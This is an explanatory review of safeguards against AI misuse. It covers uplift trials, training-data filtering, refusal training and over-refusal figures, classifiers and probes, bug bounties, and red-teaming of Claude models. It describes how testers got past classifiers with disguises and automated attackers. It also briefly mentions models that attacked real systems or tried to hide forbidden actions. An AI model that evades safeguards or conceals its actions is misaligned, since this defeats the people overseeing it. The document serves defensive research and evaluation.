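The best evidence about novices comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings together major AI developers, coordinated the trial and helped pay for it. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main outcome measure before the trial began.

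In the summer of 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Neither group could ask anyone for help.

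The tasks used harmless materials to model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff scored them in mixed batches without knowing which group had made each one.

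Four people with the models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The table gives the uplift for each task, with its 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the results).

| Task | Absolute uplift in percentage points | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
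| Growing human cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing virus particles | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes no effect. The evidence of a benefit was strongest for growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. This result is weaker evidence than its significance suggests, because the people who dropped out of the two groups may differ, and because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

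The main result leaves open the possibility that the models helped. An absolute uplift of 6.9 points, the top of the interval, would roughly double the control group's success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The trial makes absolute gains that large unlikely, but it can't rule out the relative gain in the forecast, where the success rate was 2.25 times as high with the models. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

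Hong and colleagues therefore looked for smaller signs of help. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated a relative uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22. They had not planned the pooled analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the findings still suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help, mostly in getting started and making partial progress.

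### Why written and physical tasks disagree

The laboratory result is surprising given how well the same models did on written tests. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, points out that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices also do much better with a model when the task is written. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

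*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two studies the most rigorous attempts so far to assess AI's biological risk empirically. Their results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A novice can hand in the model's answer on a written task, but in a laboratory they have to notice when the answer is wrong, ask a useful follow-up question and carry out the instructions by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

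The final measure was also stricter, because a person who fails one task in a sequence fails the whole sequence, however good the advice on the others. In each group, fewer than one in five participants assembled the DNA, and fewer than one in five produced the virus.

The need for practical skill may not keep protecting against misuse. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half the control group learned to do it from the internet. Assembling DNA proved much harder, partly because it required choosing the right fragments and chemicals, which the models often got wrong. People with a model submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. These errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge, which a better model could fill.

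### How far the results carry

The speed of AI progress is the biggest problem for these trials. The laboratory study began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it ended. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released newer models, and they have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The study is still useful as a baseline, because it shows how novices perform with only the internet, and researchers could repeat it with newer models.

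To make trials possible before release, Anthropic runs shorter ones on an early version of a model, then uses automated tests to check that the released version has similar abilities. This brings back some of the dependence on automated tests that the trials were meant to avoid.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A determined attacker might spend months learning to get more out of a model, whereas these participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions.

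The evidence on this point is mixed. People who used the models more in the laboratory were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, though the confidence interval was wide enough to include a sizeable benefit. In its protocol trial, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with extra tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, only slightly fewer than the 4.3 for people using the model, so poor use of the model doesn't seem to have been the main limit in that trial.

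The difficulty of the stand-in task also matters. Even a helpful model may make no visible difference if almost everyone fails, as happened with the core sequence, or if almost everyone succeeds and there is no room for improvement. Larger pilot studies would help researchers choose a suitable task, and scoring partial progress makes a poor choice matter less. Before learning which group was which, Hong and colleagues cut the required virus yield to a fifth of the original target because they had given participants too little material to reach that target.

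The tasks were in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain dangerous materials or join the steps into one continuous project. In other ways the tasks were harder, since a real attacker could recruit a friend with laboratory training.

Publishing a trial is risky because an attacker could learn what to practise from a detailed account of where novices fail. Epoch AI accepts that this may partly explain why developers reveal so little about their biological tests, but doubts that it is the full reason. The laboratory trial supports that doubt. Hong and colleagues used unconnected, harmless materials for the different tasks and had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts approve publication. They were then able to release their results, statistical plan and analysis code.

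### Which companies run such trials

Few developers report trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examined the flagship models of nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June, and found no documented uplift trial for any of them. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers mentions uplift studies, but only as one example of how to evaluate a model.

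The finding depends on which model counts as the flagship. The index judged Anthropic on Opus 4.7, whose tests did not include such a trial, but Anthropic had reported the protocol trial for Mythos Preview in April. Mythos Preview was the more capable model, so its results offer a rough upper estimate for Opus 4.7, at least for biologists writing protocols. They don't update the laboratory results for novices.

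Google's case is harder to defend. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro drew on preliminary results from the Panoplia trial, which had tested the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Finding little uplift from an older model is weak evidence that a stronger one is safe. The institute also found no mention of a randomised trial from OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card. This gap matters less for the risk of novices doing harm, because OpenAI already treats its recent models as High in biology and applies stronger safeguards to them.

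The lack of trials matters more when a company decides that a model is still below the next threshold. For Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that Anthropic based this decision mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Red-teamers can find serious mistakes in a model's advice, but measuring uplift also requires a comparable group that attempts the same work without the model.

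## Research on preventing misuse

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, then add later safeguards such as refusal training, classifiers, account bans and vetted access. Each of these measures uses computing power, removes useful knowledge or frustrates legitimate users.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A language model learns first from a huge collection of text and later from practice tasks with scored results. Developers can find and delete dangerous material in both before training starts, and a jailbreak can't bring out knowledge the model never acquired. But the same material often has good uses. For example, a model that has read nothing about how viruses infect cells is little help to a vaccine researcher.

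Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, measured the effect on hacking in October 2026, shortly before it published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security-related text in the general data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

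Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. The models had to write working attacks for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. They received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, and that a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

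The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with far more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Programming and hacking probably require many of the same skills.

Allowing three attempts may hide part of the effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%, a slightly wider gap.

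Moonshot's modest goal was to keep an open model from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, though Maier points out that outsiders can't check this comparison because it relies on an internal test. The cuts may well have achieved Moonshot's goal, but they left the model useful to an attacker.

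### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer collects harmful and harmless requests and adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But the model keeps its dangerous knowledge, so an attacker who finds the right wording may extract it.

The main drawback is that models refuse people who have good reasons to ask. GPT-6 Astra refused 16 of the 60 Gryphon questions about tacit laboratory knowledge. A biologist might ask any of those questions in ordinary work, and the model usually has only the text of the conversation to distinguish the biologist from an attacker.

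In tests of misuse, incompetence can look like refusal. AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks models to carry out harmful tasks with several steps, bases its main score on how much of each task the model completes. A model can therefore get a good safety score either by refusing or by trying to help and failing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark as part of a comparison of 18 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* The safest score, 0.89 out of 1, went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on a difficult science test. The safety score doesn't show whether it refused nearly everything or tried the tasks and failed.

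### Classifiers that read the conversation

A separate classifier can block an answer even when a jailbreak has caused the main model to produce it. In Anthropic's approach, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), staff write a "constitution" that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. A language model uses this list to generate many example conversations, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, the company can revise the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

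The original system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Together they increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made the system awkward to use in a commercial product.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older pair of classifiers also had a weakness. Attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. The researchers, all at Anthropic, therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run than the older pair.

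Most of their later work went into reducing that overhead. They put a classifier that needs little compute in front of the more demanding one. The first classifier screens every conversation and flags those that need a closer look. It doesn't refuse anything itself, so its false alarms use some extra compute but don't affect users.

In the final version, a linear probe screens traffic first. As a model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the conversation looks. The model calculates the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe passes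 about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about CBRN weapons. An answer counts as useful if it is at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
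|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Good evidence shows that the newest design adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23% for the oldest.

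The new techniques probably account for little of the drop in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the original study's 0.38%, but their own version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The evidence on robustness is even weaker, because the red-teamers found few vulnerabilities. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Even this comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

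Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Paid volunteers also found none for the design with two exchange classifiers, but experts working outside the bounty programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends a good deal on who does the testing.

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may also get worse answers from the model. When the researchers used two such disguises on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

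These classifiers cover only CBRN weapons, and their refusals may fall heavily on a small group of users. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. In a hypothetical example, if 1% of all requests concerned biology and every refusal fell on those, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology requests were refused.

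### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it flags will be harmful.

In general, if a share *b* of requests is harmful, and the classifier flags a share *h* of harmful requests and a share *f* of innocent ones, then the share of flags that are real is

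*hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

In this example, catching every harmful request would raise the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Halving the false alarms would nearly double that share. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

A second check can make flags much more accurate. If another classifier checks the 10,095 flagged requests, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the innocent ones, about 90 harmful and 100 innocent requests remain flagged. Nearly half of the flagged requests are then harmful, although the system misses about ten harmful requests instead of five.

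This assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both misjudge the same virology questions, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the company does with a flag. Refusing one answer is a minor nuisance, so 10,000 wrongful refusals in 10 million requests may be acceptable. But if the company closed accounts after a single flag, more than 99% of the closures would be mistakes.

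### Monitoring accounts and vetting users

Developers can partly solve this problem by checking an account's history. If each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an innocent user who sends 20 requests has about a 0.02% chance of getting two or more flags, while an attacker who sends 20 harmful requests will almost certainly get several. Software can find accounts with repeated flags, and a reviewer can read the conversations before the company decides on a ban.

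The calculation is too optimistic for the people most likely to be affected, because a virologist's requests resemble each other and one false alarm makes others more likely. Monitoring also takes reviewers' time and intrudes on users' privacy. A banned user can open another account, and an attacker can spread requests over several accounts from the start. Companies have difficulty measuring how well any of this works, since they can count the accounts they ban but not the attackers they never notice.

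Vetting means judging users before a conversation starts instead of during it. Applicants give evidence of who they are and why they need a less restricted model, such as Claude Mythos 5.2.

Once vetted virologists have their own access, the developer can block more biology on the public version without obstructing as much legitimate work. However, stricter public filters burden people who would use the model well but have no institution to vouch for them, such as independent security researchers, and vetted accounts are more valuable to thieves.

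### Which safeguards survive the release of the weights

Classifiers, account bans and vetting depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, so they no longer apply once anyone can download the weights. Forkast, a trade news site, notes that people can copy the 1.4-terabyte Kimi K3 and run it on machines with no outside connection, where nobody can monitor its use.

A model released with open weights keeps its refusal training, but users can train it away, as OpenAI did when testing gpt-oss. Removing hazardous material from the training data offers more lasting protection, because a user who wants the missing knowledge has to add it back to the model.

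*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested how hard it is to undo the effect of filtering a model's training data by training the model further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after the main training. Filtering also worked well when combined with some of those methods.

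The paper asks whether 300 million tokens of retraining is enough. It would probably stop a casual user. But developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so an attacker with a lot of money and suitable documents could go much further. An attacker could also skip the retraining and give the model the missing documents to read, or connect it to a search engine.

Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models stay useful. The Decoder reports that AISI estimated the performance gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

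By that estimate, a classifier on the best closed model keeps an ability from attackers for less than a year, unless open-model developers also restrict it. A delay of a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. It is less valuable against a biological threat, since vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer to prepare.

### What developers choose to study

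The safeguards above are only part of what developers call safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine approaches and added two newer ones on which the companies had published nothing. They also considered how much reason a company had to pursue each approach, regardless of what it had published.

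A review of AI companies' safety papers identified three approaches with few or no papers where the companies' incentives were not expected to grow much. The approaches it covered include multi-agent safety, which deals with harm that arises when AI systems interact. The number of papers is an imperfect measure of effort, because a company may keep details of its safeguards secret to avoid helping attackers. The review's count also ended before Anthropic published its classifiers.

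Most misuse happens after release, so it is important to study how people use models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used AI models to sort papers by subject and estimated that only about 15% to 35% of those on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with problems after release. The paper attributes part of Google DeepMind's work on privacy and security to the company's commercial interest in selling secure cloud services.

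The same study gives some reason to doubt that profit alone explains research priorities. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the academic ones. Academics have their own incentives, such as to choose problems that fit into a publishable experiment, and they rarely have access to records of how people use commercial models.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a clear recent example of priorities changing. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now put more weight on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

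His reasons are mainly about safety. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress.

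Most of this research concerns harm from the model's own conduct, but methods for reading activations can also help prevent misuse, as the probe in Anthropic's weapons classifiers does. Two of the best-equipped teams have, at about the same time, moved away from the long-term project of fully understanding these models. The risk is that if a full understanding turns out to be necessary, fewer people with access to the most capable models will be working on it.

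### Safety scores that rise with capability

Counting papers doesn't show whether the research makes models safer. Developers often use benchmarks to measure that, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. The paper defines safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety advances. This can happen without intent to deceive if a bigger model automatically scores higher on a "safety" test.

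The researchers, led from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. They used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, and the combined score captured about 71% of the variation between models. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings have the same order, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

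Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which rates how well answers match human preferences. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

More capable models tended to do worse on the tests most relevant to misuse. They tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak, with correlations between capability and resistance ranging from −28.4% to −42.8% across three kinds of jailbreak. Ren and colleagues also used WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, and counted a high score as unsafe. The correlations between safety and capability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. A developer therefore can't easily present greater capability as safety progress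 on these measures, and safeguards have to improve as models become more capable to keep the risk from rising.

A benchmark can still be useful when the correlation is high. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes may be safer in a hospital, even if the improvement came from general training. A test can also mislead when it is used for the wrong purpose. Ren and colleagues discuss the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It can fairly compare two methods on the same model, but across different models it mostly measures accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%, compared with only 20.1% for another measure of the same property.

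In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The researchers note that this could mean some of the benchmarks are invalid, or that people use one word for several different things. One score from a widely used test of social bias agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and it is often the only measure of bias that companies report with a new model.

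Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement among benchmarks for AI agents, and showed how easily small samples mislead. Across seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed to carry out more harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship disappeared across 18 models (+0.02). The exact figures in the 2024 study should therefore be treated with caution too, although its main finding is hard to dismiss because it covered 26 models and found very high correlations.

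The R-Judge benchmark can reward a model for calling everything unsafe. It asks models to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. In real traffic, where harmful requests are rare, the same program would block every harmless request too.

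Tests of harmful requests gave more encouraging results. After allowing for the models' general knowledge, AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate jailbreak test (+0.72), though the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure models' willingness to help with harm, which is only one part of preventing misuse.

### Who is best placed to do the research

The case for developer-run research is strongest when the work requires access to a model's internals. Outsiders could not have built Anthropic's probe, because they can't see Claude's activations. Anthropic also ran the new system on real traffic for a month, which gave a much better estimate of wrongful refusals than any public set of questions could have. Moonshot needed two trained versions of a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters to measure the effect of removing data. Both companies could put their results straight into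 a product, and both published partly unflattering findings.

The improvements still reflect commercial interests. The best-supported gain from Anthropic's classifier research is a lower computing bill, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that cost and refusals had limited the older system's usefulness. The company's interests and the public's mostly coincide here, because a developer can run a filter on every model if it adds 1% to costs, but may be tempted to switch it off or keep it for a few models if it adds 23%.

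Developers' interests diverge from the public's when a safeguard brings in no customers. A company that sells access to a closed model has less reason to study protections that still work after the weights are published, although the risk of theft gives it some. Companies also gain little from tests that might show their own models are easier to misuse than a rival's. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy West Point, found no apparent plans to measure systematically how the leading models respond when a user asks for help with a terrorist attack. Outsiders could do much of that work with an ordinary account, and they would be better placed than any developer to compare the companies fairly.

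## Testing the safeguards, and misuse found after release

Once a developer has combined refusal training, classifiers and monitoring into one system, it gets people to attack that system. One of the best-documented examples is Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable's safeguards had to prevent the public from using Mythos's hacking capabilities.

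### Who attacks the system before release

For these tests, Anthropic wrote realistic hacking tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw or building ransomware. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would probably mean the safeguards had worked. Testers then tried to get Fable 5, or Claude Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards, to complete the tasks.

Anthropic's staff built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of an older Claude model. The security companies Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked the system by hand and with their own tools. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, organised a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the failures they find. AISI chose its own methods.

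| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty (on Opus 4.8) | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two breaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty (on Fable 5) | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | None |
| Trajectory Labs (on Opus 4.8) | Five days adapting an earlier method, and about five more on another technique | A working browser exploit and some simpler tasks |
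| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

No one found a universal jailbreak. None of the 2,000 bounty submissions succeeded, but AISI's team had a partial success within hours. The results differ partly because the bounty counted only completed tasks, whereas AISI also reported answers to single questions. The bounty hunters also couldn't connect their own software to the model to automate their attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a filter had stopped them. Anthropic acknowledges both limits. A criminal with a paid account might face neither, so AISI's partial success is more informative than the bounty result.

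Anthropic had expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's results don't contradict that, but AISI, whose testers were among the strongest, was still working on its attack when Anthropic released the model to the public.

### Success rates, hours and useful answers

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts or tasks in which the attacker gets what they want. It is most useful for comparing systems under the same attack. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its ordinary safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5, a large improvement. The success rate is much less useful for predicting how a different attacker would do. Another of Anthropic's testers tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and none worked, but a developer can prepare for methods that are already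 public.

Government testers often measure effort instead, by recording how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which is consistent with that ratio.

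Safeguards have improved, but unevenly, and AISI's team eventually broke every system it tested. In Davies's tests, getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Models with open weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, which suggests that developers get stronger safeguards by working on them directly, not just by making models more capable.

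The team was still getting past safeguards in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is quick, but few people have the team's skills.

When a jailbreak takes a few hours to find, the protection those hours provide depends on how quickly the developer notices and closes it. An attacker has to keep finding new jailbreaks if each one is closed within a day, but can use the same one for months if nobody notices. The hours measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, and someone who buys or copies a finished method avoids most of that effort. The hours are also hard to compare between models. AISI warned against using its time on Fable 5 as a measure of relative robustness, because it had spent part of that time adapting its methods to long tasks.

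Testers also have to determine whether the answer they obtained would help an attacker. Anthropic's newer automated tests check this directly by running the attack in an isolated environment and confirming, for example, that the model's ransomware has encrypted the victim's files. Someone has to judge this when the answer is written or when several models contribute.

Trajectory Labs' tests of the next public model, Fable 5.1, show how much can depend on that judgement. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that one consisted of work its policy allows and six never led to a working attack. The other four did, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

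Anthropic counted none of these as an exploit by Fable 5.1 alone, and said it expected weaker models to get similar results unaided. That expectation may be right, and the natural way to test it would be to give the weaker model the same tasks without Fable's help. An attacker cares only whether the combination works, so a developer that tests its model in isolation will miss harm that needs two models.

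### What the bounties pay, and what they have found

Bounties attract people a developer would not think to hire. In an early trial of the weapons classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which the *Constitutional Classifiers* study defined as one that produced detailed answers to all ten.

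Anthropic then revised the system and, in February 2025, invited the public to try to jailbreak it in a challenge with eight levels. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass them all using different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams shared $55,000. One team found a universal jailbreak, another found one that was borderline universal, and the other two passed every level using several methods.

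In later programmes, developers have paid more and told the public less. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the weapons classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the company has since raised its top reward to $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could choose to give smaller awards for partial success. The programme covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

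In July, OpenAI doubled the reward in its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, and made the programme permanent and private. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement doesn't say how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won.

OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of successes without revealing their methods. Keeping the methods secret is sensible, since a published jailbreak could help an attacker. But an unclaimed prize is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work if a hundred experts tried for a month than if ten people tried for an afternoon, so readers need those figures to judge it.

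### What 300 clean attempts can prove

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

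*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If testers fail to break a safeguard in 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is still about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

The 2,000 failed submissions in the private bounty on Fable 5 put an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

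Even these figures are too optimistic, because the attempts weren't independent. One person may submit fifty versions of the same idea, and if the idea is bad, all fifty will fail. Counting people instead of attempts is safer. In the early trial of the weapons classifiers, none of the 183 participants succeeded, so the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.6% per person. At that rate, up to five or six of the 339 people in the next challenge might have found a universal jailbreak. One team did, and a second came close. That result is consistent with the bound, although Anthropic had changed the system between the two tests.

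A more serious problem is that the formula assumes future attempts will resemble past ones, whereas a skilled attacker studies what failed and tries something different. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 possible approaches always works and the rest always fail. A tester who makes 300 attempts, choosing an approach at random each time, has about a three in four chance of missing it and reporting a success rate of at most 1%. An attacker who finds that approach will then succeed every time, and so will everyone the attacker tells. The bound describes the average attempt in the test, so it doesn't measure the damage that the most effective attack could do.

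In the tests of Fable 5, for example, Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks, and AISI had a limited jailbreak within hours. These results and the private bounty's use different units and definitions of success, but a bound of 0.15% from the bounty would still have been a poor guide to what the other attackers achieved.

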